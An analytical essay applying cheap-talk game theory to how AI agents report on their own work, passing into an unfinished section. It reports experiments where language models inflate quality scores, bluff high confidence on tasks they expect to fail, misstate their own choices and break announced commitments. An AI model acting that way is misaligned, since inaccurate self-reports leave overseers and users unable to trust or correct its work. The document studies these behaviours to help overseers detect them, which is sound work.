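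The engineers gain nothing by discounting the strategic agents' reports, because those agents adjust their reports to bring the error back to the 0.1 they aim for. The honest agents don't adjust theirs, so each increase in the discount makes the engineers underrate honest work a little more. Each engineer still has a good reason to discount, because at the start, one who does so alone cuts her loss from 0.005 to 0.0025. Discounting does harm when all the engineers do it and the strategic agents react.

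A receiver with a crude understanding of the sender can thus do better than one who has studied the averages. *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations* (Jehiel and Koessler, 2008) has a related result for Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, where a receiver who groups situations coarsely may get more information from the sender.

### Deployed and retrained models

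The following argument is based on these sender-receiver models, not on findings about AI systems. A deployed AI model's weights do not change between updates, so the fixed-rule sender describes it better.

However, a model with fixed weights may still inflate its scores by different amounts. The inflation may depend on the kind of job, so the average inflation on last month's routine fixes may not suit this month's security patches. It may also depend on what the model reads, so the model may report higher scores if its instructions mention that the engineer subtracts 0.2 from every score.

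The adapting sender represents a model whose developer retrains it on overseers' reactions, but only if the people who reward its reports in training also apply the discount. One engineer among thousands of users has almost no influence on the next version, so the sender is practically fixed for her, even though all the users together may be increasing the inflation.

Retraining happens in steps, so the receiver has time to adjust between updates. Suppose each update raises inflation by 0.1 and she receives 1,000 reports before the next one. If she reviews the first 25 jobs and then adjusts her discount, she errs by 0.1 on those 25 reports and hardly at all on the rest, for an average loss of about 0.0006 per report. If she keeps the old discount, her average loss is 0.01. Reviewing jobs after every update therefore protects her well until scores begin to cluster at the top of the scale.

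Those reviews would also show her which kind of sender she faces. If inflation stays the same from one version to the next, training is not responding to the discounts. If inflation keeps rising after overseers start to subtract more, training probably is responding, though a change in the jobs or in the rest of the training could produce the same pattern.

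## Reputation when reports are repeated

An engineer who keeps working with the same agent eventually finds out whether some of its claims were true. Each report affects both what she does with the current job and how far she believes the agent next time. A strategic agent has to weigh these two effects against each other. Wanting to be believed later often makes it more truthful, but can also make a well-meaning agent less truthful.

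### Telling the truth in order to lie later

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, and may at some point benefit from exploiting that credibility.

We can illustrate the steps with a two-job version of the yes-or-no example, using made-up numbers. As before, 60% of work is correct, and the engineer gains 1 by accepting correct work and loses 4 by accepting faulty work. Trusting a yes is therefore worthwhile only if at least 62.5% of senders are honest. If she accepts a job, she later learns whether it was faulty. A strategic agent gains 1 if she accepts its first job and 2 if she accepts its second.

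Suppose 80% of agents are honest. On the second job, a strategic agent says yes whatever the quality because it has no reputation left to protect. On the first job, a strategic agent with faulty work can say yes and get 1, but the engineer then discovers the lie and rejects its second job. If it admits the fault, it gets nothing now and 2 later, so it tells the truth. The engineer earns 0.6 on the first job, as much as if every agent were honest, and 0.28 on the second, when strategic agents say yes even to faulty work. If those agents cared only about the current job, she would earn 0.28 on the first job and 0.36 on the second, because she would have learned something about whom to trust from the early lies and admissions. Her total would then be 0.64 instead of 0.88.

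Reputation can make reports useful even when too few senders are honest for a single report to be worth anything. With h = 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which strategic agents lie about 40% of their faulty first jobs. A yes is then correct 88% of the time, and the engineer earns 0.28 on the first job instead of 0. In this example, an agent can improve its reputation for honesty only by admitting a fault, which raises its chance of being honest from 50% to 62.5%. At 62.5%, the engineer is indifferent about trusting the agent on the second job. She trusts it half the time, which is just enough to make admitting a fault as attractive as lying. An agent whose first job was correct stays at 50%, and she does not trust it, because every agent with correct work would have said yes.

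The lie was easy to detect here because agents knew for certain whether their work was correct. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose own information is noisy, such as insiders who make announcements about an asset. Honest senders are then sometimes wrong too, so a false claim no longer proves a lie. Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that an agent is honest when she merges work it has called correct. If such claims turn out false 10% of the time from honest agents and 40% of the time from strategic ones, a failure lowers her belief to 50% instead of zero. A strategic agent can therefore mislead its audience repeatedly without the audience ever becoming certain that it is dishonest.

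How often a biased sender lies depends on the reputation it already has. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives a numerical example in which a biased adviser values the later decision ten times as much as the current one. She lies most of the time if her reputation is very low or very high, since one more report would hardly change it. In between, she tells the truth more often to build her reputation. If she values the two decisions equally, she always lies.

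This reasoning applies to an AI system only if the trust it receives later somehow shapes its reports. Training that rewards each report separately, based on the reader's immediate reaction, would give a model no incentive to build a reputation. Training on long projects might provide that incentive if an early false claim makes the user less willing to cooperate with the model.

### When the wish to look honest distorts reports

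Sobel, and later Benabou and Laroque, assumed that a good sender tells the truth. Morris lets the good sender choose her message too, and finds that she may lie to look good.

His model applies easily to a coding agent that reports to an engineer on its work. The code is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the agent's private tests give the right answer 75% of the time. The engineer relies on the code in proportion to her probability that it is sound. Well-meaning agents share her aims, while biased agents want her to rely on the code as much as possible. There are two jobs, and after each one she learns whether the code was sound.

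On the last job, a well-meaning agent reports its test result truthfully and a biased one always says "sound". The more the engineer believes the agent means well, the more weight she gives to "sound". Both types therefore want to have a good reputation when they reach the last job. The biased agent wants to exploit it, and the well-meaning agent wants the engineer to listen to its accurate advice.

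On the first job, biased agents call work sound more often than well-meaning agents do, so saying "sound" lowers an agent's reputation even if the report turns out to be right. Suppose half of agents mean well and report truthfully, while the biased half always says "sound". By Morris's formulas, the probability that an agent means well falls from 50% to 43% if it says "sound" and is right, and to 20% if it says "sound" and is wrong. If it says "faulty", the probability rises to 100%, whatever the truth. A well-meaning agent with a clean test result therefore has a reason to call its work faulty, because the engineer will believe it on the next job, even though some good code will be discarded on this one.

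With these numbers, the temptation to lie is weak. The same formulas imply that a well-meaning agent would start to lie only if the second decision mattered about twelve times as much as the first. But that ratio is plausible if the second decision stands for everything the agent will report on later. Morris also analyses an endless series of decisions and finds that length has opposing effects on the temptation. A truthful adviser would earn a high reputation in time anyway, but a lie that speeds this up sacrifices relatively little.

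If the later decision matters enough, the engineer learns nothing from the first report. Once well-meaning agents start calling sound work "faulty" to set themselves apart from biased ones, that report becomes weaker evidence of a fault. False reports of "faulty" then do less harm to the current decision, which makes them more tempting. Meanwhile, "sound" becomes more suspect, until even biased agents gain nothing by saying it and every type sends the same reports.

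Whether the engineer should track reputations depends on three effects. When she does, biased agents give less biased reports and she learns whom to trust, but well-meaning agents may withhold good news. Morris shows that any of these effects can dominate. Tracking reputations is certain to do harm only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

The result also depends on the kind of good sender and on noise. A literally honest sender never tells this lie, which adds to the case for literal honesty over well-meaning strategy. Morris notes that reputation could enforce truth-telling if the agent could later prove what its tests had shown, for example with a saved log.

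### The Confidence Game

In these models, the receiver gets feedback after every report. But an engineer who turns down an agent's offer and writes the code herself never learns whether the agent would have succeeded. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) includes this missing feedback in a model where an AI agent reports its confidence before a user decides whether to delegate.

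The user can do a task herself, which always succeeds and leaves her with 0.5 after her effort. If she delegates, she pays a fee of 0.1 and gets 1 if the agent succeeds. Tasks are easy or hard for the agent, which succeeds on 85% of easy ones and 15% of hard ones. It knows which it faces. Delegating is worth 0.75 to her on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, so she wants to delegate only the easy ones, and needs a success probability of at least 0.6. (These are the values from the paper's experiment. The theory is more general.)

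The agent reports "high" or "low" confidence. It is either honest or strategic and, separately, either able or less able. Easy tasks make up 80% of an able agent's tasks and 20% of a less able agent's. A strategic agent wants fees, which it collects whether or not it succeeds. The model has two rounds, and the user sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated the task. Two rounds are a simplification, but Arghal and colleagues argue that the second can stand for the whole remaining relationship, because the agent is protecting its reputation in either case.

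In the second round a strategic agent always reports high if the user responds to reports at all. In the first, one might hope that reputation would keep it honest, as it did in the two-job example. It can't. Suppose the user believed that every agent reported honestly. A high report would mean an easy task, and easy tasks fail 15% of the time no matter who reports them, so she would read a failure as bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high, collect the fee, fail 85% of the time and lose no trust. It would even look more able, since able agents see more easy tasks. Strategic agents would therefore bluff, which contradicts the belief that they are honest. (For the first round, the proof assumes that the players do not later settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another one available.)

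Reputation can still have an effect under this argument, but a failure can count against the agent only if the user already expects some bluffing.

### What one failure costs

How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on whether its reputation would survive a failure. Arghal and colleagues divide reputations into three regions, assuming that strategic agents bluff on every hard task and that the user delegates only after a high report.

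In the *robust* region, the user still trusts the agent after a failure. For example, if she is 90% sure that the agent is honest and thinks it is equally likely to be able or unable, a failure lowers her belief in its honesty to 57%, and she still delegates in the second round. Bluffing has no downside for the agent here, so it bluffs on every hard task.

In the *fragile* region, the user keeps delegating after a success but stops after a failure. If she starts at 50% for both honesty and ability, a failure lowers her belief in the agent's honesty to 13%. A bluff earns the agent the current fee but loses it the next one with probability 0.85. If the agent puts weight δ on the first round and 1 − δ on the second, it bluffs on every hard task when δ is greater than 0.85(1 − δ), or when δ is above 0.46.

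A more patient agent in this region bluffs on some hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck again, which would restore the incentive to bluff. If her beliefs in its honesty and ability both start at 50%, in equilibrium it bluffs on 65% of hard tasks. Admitting that a task is hard raises her belief in its honesty to 74% and lowers her belief in its ability to 20%, which leaves her just willing to delegate to it next time. Within this range, making the agent more patient changes the user's readiness to give it another chance but not how often it bluffs.

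In the *exposed* region, a high report counts so heavily against the agent's honesty that, if the user delegates after it, the agent loses her trust even if it succeeds. The agent bluffs every time only if it values the current fee more than the next one. With the experiment's numbers, this region is tiny and lies where the user is almost certain that the agent is not able.

An agent might also under-report by calling an easy task hard. It benefits from this only if a low report leaves the user at least as willing to delegate as a high one would. That response makes sense only if hard tasks produce high reports at least as often as easy tasks do. Honest agents, a share h of all agents, report high on every easy task. On hard tasks only strategic agents report high, and they make up at most 1 − h. Under-reporting can therefore benefit an agent only if h is at most one half, and Arghal and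 colleagues prove that for this to happen in equilibrium, h must be strictly less than one half.

Such equilibria do exist. In them, a strategic agent reports low on every easy task and high on some hard ones. It reports high partly so that the user will turn it away, since nobody sees it fail at a task it never received. But these equilibria require a user who treats professed doubt as a good sign and confidence as a bad one. Chen and colleagues' assumption that better states never lead to lower messages would exclude them.

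### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then replaced the agent with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they gave the model the rules and payoffs, told it that it was a strategic agent of high ability, and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. They also told it its true chance of success on the task, 0.85 or 0.15, so a false report could not come from ignorance about its own abilities.

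They tried 25 combinations of the user's beliefs about honesty and ability with each of four values of δ, and gave the model 20 easy and 20 hard tasks in each of the 100 resulting situations. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks. It also did so on 56% of the hard tasks, despite having information that it would probably fail them. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations.

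The rates below are for hard tasks, averaged over the 16 belief combinations in which the user would trust a high report:

| Weight on the first round (δ) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust region, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile region, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile region, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

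In the fragile region, the model stays close to the equilibrium until δ passes the threshold of 0.46. Its bluffing then rises, but by less than the theory predicts. Its bluffing jumps by nearly the same amount in the robust region, even though it would lose nothing from a failure there and so should bluff every time.

The model bluffed less than the theory's agent because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. The prompt made the model write down the payoff it expected from each report, and where those payoffs differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. But it put the chance that the user would accept a high report at 68% in situations where she was certain to accept it. On hard tasks in the robust region, it expected only 44% of a second-round fee that was guaranteed. A model that judged the user's trust more accurately would presumably bluff more.

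The bluffing rate depends on the wording of the prompt. It ranged from 56% to 86% across the five versions for which Arghal and colleagues report a rate, and the headline figure of 56% is the lowest. A more basic limit is that the prompt supplied the motive. The experiment shows that a model can misreport for gain when told to play a strategic character, but it doesn't measure how often the model would do so in ordinary use, where nobody has assigned it a payoff.

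In a second experiment, the same model did not know its true chances of answering correctly. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level problems, and stated its confidence in each answer. It answered each question once outside the game and once inside it. With repeats, this gave 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Inside the game |
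|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 19 points |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Correct when stated confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

Overconfidence doubled, but higher stated confidence accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from the model answering worse inside the game, and Arghal and colleagues could not establish why. The fall in the fourth row is better evidence of harm to the user because it compares right and wrong answers within the same setting. The model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only half as well inside the game. It could report any number between 0 and 1, but more than half of its reports there were exactly 1, much as reports cluster at the top of the scale in the one-shot models.

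### What the bluffing costs the user

No people took part in either experiment, so Arghal and colleagues calculated how bluffing would affect a user's earnings if agents reported as they did in the first experiment. They compared a naive user, who delegates after every high report, with a sophisticated user, who knows how often strategic agents bluff. The benchmark was how much more a user would earn with honest agents than by doing everything herself.

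On average, the naive user loses 68% of that gain. She gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task but loses 0.45 when an agent bluffs on a hard one, so each bluff cancels the gain from nearly two easy tasks. Suppose half of agents are honest and half are able. If the strategic agents bluff on 56% of hard tasks, she loses half of the possible gain, and if they bluff on all of them, she loses 90%. The 68% figure uses measured bluffing rates for the first round and assumes constant bluffing in the second, so an overall loss of around 70% is expected. About two thirds of her loss comes from the second round, where the bluffing is assumed.

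Information loss, which even the sophisticated user suffers, makes up 71% of the total loss, and credulity loss makes up the other 29%. They equal about 48% and 20% of the possible gain, respectively. The sophisticated user's only remedy is to stop delegating, which means giving up the easy tasks along with the hard ones. When she thinks 90% of agents are honest, she rarely has reason to stop, and information loss makes up 95% of the total, compared with 59% when she thinks 10% are honest.

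"Beyond recovery" here means that a user cannot recover the loss if they can only accept or decline, face a fixed pattern of bluffing and consider only the current task. Arghal and colleagues point out that a forward-looking user would sometimes delegate just to see what happened. The 68% figure also depends on the prompt, and rises to 85% with the version that produced the least informative reports. The calculation probably overstates the loss somewhat, because it applies the bluffing rate measured for able agents to less able ones too. In a check on 20 situations, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when the prompt described the agent as less able.

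If every agent is strategic, a naive user would do better without an agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. When more than 73% are able, she earns more than a user who knows exactly how often agents bluff but has wrong beliefs about who they are.

Suppose all agents are strategic and able, and bluff on half of their hard tasks in the first round. The sophisticated user knows this bluffing rate but thinks half of agents are honest and half are less able. In the first round, both users delegate after every high report and earn 0.655. In the second, the naive user does the same and earns 0.61. The sophisticated user takes a failure or a low report as a sign that the agent is probably not able, so she stops delegating if she has seen either, which happens 30.5% of the time. But 80% of the agent's tasks are easy and it was still worth employing, so she earns only 0.576.

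The naive user does better here only because her trust happens to suit the agents she meets. If none of them were capable, the same trust would lead to a loss more than five times as large as the gain honest agents would have brought. Arghal and colleagues also prove that knowing the reporting rule never hurts a user whose beliefs about the population are correct. An overseer who studies how agents exaggerate therefore also needs a sound estimate of how many agents are honest and how capable the agents are.

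## How people and language models report in experiments

Economists have run the sender-receiver game with paid volunteers since the 1990s. Senders usually reveal more than they would in any equilibrium, and receivers trust the messages more than they should. Language models have now played the same game and revealed even more than human senders do.

### What people do

The usual name for this pattern, overcommunication, comes from Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006). In their experiment, as described in Blume, Lai and Lim's survey, the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The sender picked a set of states, and the receiver saw one number drawn at random from that set. Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as theory predicts. But even when the bias was so large that babbling was the only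 equilibrium, messages still depended on the state and receivers acted on them.

Neither side gained from this, since average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium ones. Cai and Wang explain why by sorting their subjects by level of reasoning, and they could classify three quarters of them. A few senders told the truth and a few receivers believed what they were told, but the two seldom met. Most of the senders they could classify reasoned one or two levels beyond truth-telling. The most common message by far was "9", which a level-2 sender sends in every state.

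People can trust a sender too readily even after playing that role themselves. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, which Blume, Lai and Lim also describe, a seller knew the quality of an asset and a buyer bid for it. The players' interests were so opposed that they should not have traded, whether or not they could talk. But when sellers could talk, buyers believed their over-optimistic claims and often bid more than the asset was worth. The subjects switched roles every round, so these buyers had just been sellers.

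Long practice doesn't always help either. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle had groups play one game for 40 rounds. Senders of one type could gain by posing as a second type, which in theory should have ruined the second type's credibility. Yet in the last five rounds, receivers still gave the second type its favourite action every time. By contrast, *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports that when two senders addressed one receiver, exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down.

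### One design in numbers

*Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) describes an experiment with 74 people, mostly students. The state was a whole number between −100 and 100. The receiver earned 320 points minus the distance between her action and the state. The sender's payoff was the same, except that the distance was measured from the state plus a "shift". Twenty points were worth a dollar.

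The shift was 80 for the first 15 rounds and 40 for the last 15, which are biases of 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.4, babbling is the only equilibrium, and the receiver should always choose 0. At 0.2, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals with a cut at −80, and the receiver should choose −90 for the lower interval and 10 for the upper. About half of the senders picked a number with a slider, and the others typed whatever they liked. The table shows the average distance between action and state. The equilibrium row is calculated, and the other rows come from Minozzi and Woon's regressions.

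| | Shift of 80 | Shift of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative equilibrium | 50 | 41 |
| Senders picked a number | 50 | 37 |
| Senders typed a message | 47 | 30 |

When senders picked numbers and the shift was 80, receivers moved about 29 points away from 0 on average, but were no closer to the state than if they had stayed at 0. They apparently lost as much by trusting the messages too much as they gained from the information in them. They did better than the equilibrium when the shift was 40, but everyone played those rounds last, so practice may explain part of the difference between the columns.

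People rarely name intervals even when they can type their own messages. A sender could play the equilibrium by typing just "below −80" or "above −80", but only 4% of typed messages named an interval, while 72% gave an exact value or action, 13% were vague, and 11% contained nothing relevant ("Rainy days are not fun"). Among typed messages containing a number, the fitted line at a shift of 40 was 29 plus 0.87 times the state. These senders added about 29 points on average, somewhat less than the full shift, though individual messages varied a lot. With the slider and a shift of 80, the slope was only 0.16, because senders reported high numbers almost regardless of the state.

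### Honesty, limited reasoning or concern for others

People may reveal too much because they dislike lying, because they care what happens to the receiver, or because they think only one or two steps ahead. The reason matters to an overseer because a sender that dislikes lying behaves partly like an honest sender, while one that tells the truth only because it doesn't think further ahead may stop doing so when it becomes more capable.

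Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested the explanations against each other on 240 students. In their main game, the state is Blue or Green with equal probability. The sender can say "Blue", "Green" or "either", and the receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The payoffs depend on the state and the receiver's choice:

| Receiver's choice | Sender gets if Blue | Sender gets if Green | Receiver gets if Blue | Receiver gets if Green |
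|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver learns nothing, chooses Z and gets 50. But a selfish sender who expects the receiver to take every message literally never lies in this game, even though she doesn't care about the truth. In state Blue, she says "Blue" and gets 80. In state Green, she says "either", which is true and gets her 50, while "Blue" would get her 30 and "Green" would get her 10. A literal receiver therefore earns 65 on average instead of 50. A receiver who reasoned one step further would realise that only senders in state Green say "either", and would respond to it with Y.

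Lafky and colleagues tested whether real senders reason like this by having most of their subjects play in teams of two. Before choosing, each member told the other what she expected the opposing team to do and why. The subjects also knew whether the current round would count towards their opponents' pay. Finally, they each rolled two dice and reported the lower number. They earned more for higher reports, which affected nobody else.

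The vast majority of truthful messages were best responses to what the senders believed about their opponents. Honesty about the dice predicted little about honesty in the games, and senders were no more helpful when the round counted for their opponents. This is good evidence for limited reasoning, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who wants to tell the truth may convince herself of beliefs that make honesty look sensible.

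Other results mostly support the same conclusion. When Hsieh and Wang (2016) cut the number of states from five to three in *Cheap Talk Games*, behaviour moved closer to equilibrium, as expected if people overcommunicate because the game is hard. Minozzi and Woon found that typed messages were more informative than those sent with a slider, and argue that a preference for honesty wouldn't explain this because it should not depend on the medium. That argument seems weaker, since typing "your number is 75" may feel more like lying than moving a slider does.

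Honesty probably still plays some part. In experiments by Gneezy (2005), cited by Lafky and colleagues, subjects passed up a gain more often when it required a lie than when the same gain did not. Blume, Lai and Lim report an estimate by Wood that gives some weight to honesty but more to limited reasoning. Senders' pupils widen more when they tell bigger lies, but this could be a sign of guilt or of effort, so eye-tracking has not settled the question.

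### Models that add their bias to the state

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the uniform game from the worked example, with states between 0 and 1 and squared losses. They collected 39,569 messages at five levels of bias. They registered the study for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, and later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3.

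Each prompt contained the state to six decimal places, the model's bias and payoff formula, and a request for one short message. One version was neutral, another included an instruction to maximise the model's payoff, and a third included a statement that accurate and honest communication is important. Every model received the same 200 states at each bias and under each version.

In place of a receiver, a statistical decoder estimated the state from each message, using a rule fitted to other messages whose true states were known. It therefore resembles an engineer who has checked many earlier reports, not a naive receiver. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured information by dividing the scale into 20 equal bins and calculating how much of the uncertainty about the bin the message removed. A score of 1 means that the message always identifies the bin, and 0 means that it gives no information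 about the bin. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages. The last two columns compare the loss of a naive receiver who reads "state plus bias" with the receiver's loss in the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias b | Information, models | Information, equilibrium | Naive receiver's loss | Equilibrium loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
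| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0064 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 |

With no bias, the models reported the exact state, and with a bias b they mostly reported the state plus b. They did not group states into intervals. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports across all three versions of the prompt were within 0.002 of that sum, so the models must have inflated nearly all their reports even when told that honesty was important. Measured information falls as the bias grows, but part of the fall may come from small decoding errors and not from vaguer reports, because an estimate that is off by 0.01 can land in the next bin.

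The inflation rule, b/q, gives an inflation of exactly b when every receiver is naive. If the models had expected half of their receivers to be sophisticated, they would have added 0.24 at a bias of 0.12 under this rule. They behaved like level-1 senders, whereas the people who typed numbers added less than the full shift on average and varied far more.

A sophisticated receiver who knows b can undo this inflation, which leaves the sender with a loss of b². A naive receiver is always off by b, but with these senders she still does better than a sophisticated receiver would in the most informative equilibrium, as the last two columns show. An overseer who trusted reports like these would lose little, as long as the bias was small and the sender did not start to anticipate her discounting.

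The reports may not be lies. Most were bare numbers, and "0.72" could mean "the state is 0.72" or "choose 0.72". A sender who recommends the action they want has not said anything false. People in Minozzi and Woon's experiment recommended an action in about 30% of their typed messages. But a coding agent that reports a quality of 0.72 for work of quality 0.6 has made a false claim about the work.

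### Ability and inclination

To test whether the models failed to play the equilibrium because they could not work it out, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. They then counted the messages that correctly stated one of its intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four older models almost never did.

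A model could pass this test by producing whatever number of intervals the prompt mentions. So in a control condition, the prompt gave a number that was too high by two, and no equilibrium has that many intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 typically used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct hint doesn't prove that it worked out the equilibrium. The standard formula may also have been in any of the models' training data.

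The reasoning models thus had at least some of the ability to play the equilibrium, but none did so unless the prompt mentioned it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models lack the propensity to play it, but note that doing so would not have helped them. At b = 0.12, a sender that reveals everything to this decoder loses 0.014, while one that plays the equilibrium loses 0.050. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A purely selfish sender that understood the decoder would also have revealed everything, so the test provides little evidence about what these models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

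But the models can't have been reacting to the decoder, because the prompts did not mention it. It is more telling that they stopped after one step of reasoning. They added exactly b, which makes sense only if the receiver believes the report, and the prompts gave them no reason to expect that.

### A reader that missed the information

The first analysis of the hint test gave a quite different result. The registered decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from these numbers to the states. This works when the messages are plain numbers. But after the hint, some messages contained "Interval 7", which the decoder read as 7, and others contained "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]", which it read as 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder put its information at 0.17 and found only two intervals.

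Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected this by treating intervals, plain values and labels separately. The information score rose to 0.54, compared with 0.53 in the equilibrium, and the number of intervals rose to six. The team also searched the messages for correct intervals without fitting anything, and that search produced the percentages in the hint test. A second mistake, in the penalty for extra intervals, had prevented the procedure from finding more than two intervals in any data, and nothing inside the original analysis had revealed either mistake.

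An overseer who has a program summarise thousands of self-reports could make the same kind of mistake. Poor results would then seem to come from uninformative senders when the reports had actually been misread. Comparing a few dozen raw reports with the program's summary would probably reveal the error.

### False messages about the model's own choices

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, the models reported on a number that the prompt gave them. Models do worse when they report on their own actions. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight models play games with two options, A and B. The model chose an option privately, then wrote the other player a message in its own words before the other player chose. The prompt did not tell the model to deceive. A person who did not know which condition each message came from recorded which option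 the model claimed. A trial counted as deceptive if that option differed from the model's actual choice.

Taylor and Bergen registered the design in advance and ran 144 trials for each model and condition. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, so a believed lie pays. In the stag hunt, both players do best by coordinating. These are the shares of deceptive trials, worked out from their counts:

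| Condition | All eight models | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude Opus | Llama 3 70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 19% | 16% | 22% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | 15% | 13% | 6% | 42% |
| All payoffs zero | 6% | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| Matching pennies, other player has already chosen | 4% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| Matching pennies, with a reminder that lying is wrong | 9% | 0% | 9% | 40% |

The rate of false messages falls from 19% to 4% when the other player has already chosen and a lie can't achieve anything. This fits the idea that the models deceive when they benefit from it. But the rate is still 15% in the stag hunt, where a false message mostly hurts the player who sends it. Some of these messages are therefore probably inconsistency rather than deception, and an overseer could not tell the two apart from a single report.

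Taylor and Bergen also conclude that models with better reasoning tend to deceive more. Across the seven models with a listed mathematics score, the correlation between that score and deception in matching pennies is about 0.5. With so few models, this could easily be chance. Newer models have since replaced all eight in the study, so the deception rates are weak evidence about current systems.

A 2026 experiment with nine frontier models found much higher rates for announced intentions. In six standard games, each agent publicly committed to an action and could then privately take another. The agents departed from their announcements in about 57% of scenarios, and most models did so without ever mentioning that they were breaking a promise. This figure includes departures that made everybody better off. The experiment also tested every possible combination of announcements, possibly including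 some that a model would not have chosen to make. The 57% is therefore a better measure of how weakly announcements bind models than of how often models try to mislead.

People show a similar contrast. Lafky and colleagues found that their subjects overcommunicated about Blue and Green, but found no overcommunication when the same subjects announced what they would do in matching pennies. An overseer therefore has a reason to give "I will leave the tests alone" less weight than "two tests failed", even when both come from the same agent.

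False messages about a choice between two options are also harder to correct than inflated numbers. An engineer can subtract 0.12 from an inflated score but can't adjust "I chose A" in the same way. Llama 3 70b misstated its choice in about half of the matching-pennies trials. Even if all its other messages were true, an opponent who believed every message would have done about as well by tossing a coin.

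### Payoffs in a prompt and incentives from training

When economists pay students for each point, the students try to score well because they want the money. A language model that reads "your payoff is −(a − x − b)²" receives nothing, and it acts on that payoff only by following the prompt. These experiments therefore measure, at least in part, how models respond to instructions.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, the required response was very simple. The payoff formula contains the state and the bias, b, and one version of the prompt included an explicit statement that the sender wants the receiver to choose close to the sum of the two. A model can output that sum without any reasoning about the receiver or the trade-off between honesty and gain. This would explain why the inflation matched b so exactly, and why it hardly mattered whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty.

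A bias from training would come without a formula. For example, a model might tend to describe finished work as slightly better than it is because people rated such descriptions more highly. The zero-bias condition is a partial check for this, since the prompt gave the models no reason to exaggerate and they reported the exact state. But the state was a random number, and training is unlikely to have rewarded models for overstating random numbers. Models with a perfect score in this condition could still have a substantial bias in reports like "all tests pass".

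Taylor and Bergen's design is somewhat closer to ordinary use because it states the rewards but doesn't ask for deception, and the rates still changed with the rewards. The Confidence Game, by contrast, assigned its model a strategic role as well as a payoff. In both experiments, the model could see the incentive when it wrote its report. Misreporting for a stated reward would not show that training gave these models a lasting aim that they pursue even when nobody states a reward, and a truthful report in such a game would not rule out such an aim.

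Some overseers face a sender whose incentive comes from its prompt. For example, a company may tell its shopping assistant to favour its own products when a customer asks for advice. The experiments apply quite directly to this customer, though a real instruction would rarely state the bias as a number that the model could add. She would also be a naive receiver, since she sees neither the instruction nor a record of earlier advice that would help her judge how far to discount the advice she gets.

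Testing whether training has biased a model's reports takes a different experiment, one that leaves payoffs out of the prompt and compares the reports with what actually happened. The engineer would make this comparison separately for claims that training may have rewarded and claims it was unlikely to reward. If the model overstates how well its own code works but not how well somebody else's code works, the difference is some evidence of a bias that didn't come from the prompt. The difference could also come from honest errors, so the engineer has to know how well the model can judge its own work.

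## Self-knowledge and honesty training in language models

A coding agent that rates its broken code at 0.8 may be overselling it. It may also have failed to detect that the code is broken, or it may be repeating the way people usually describe finished work. The games so far have mostly dealt with overselling. The other two causes harm the overseer in different ways, and an overseer who mistakes one cause for another will apply the wrong correction.

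### Overselling, ignorance and recitation

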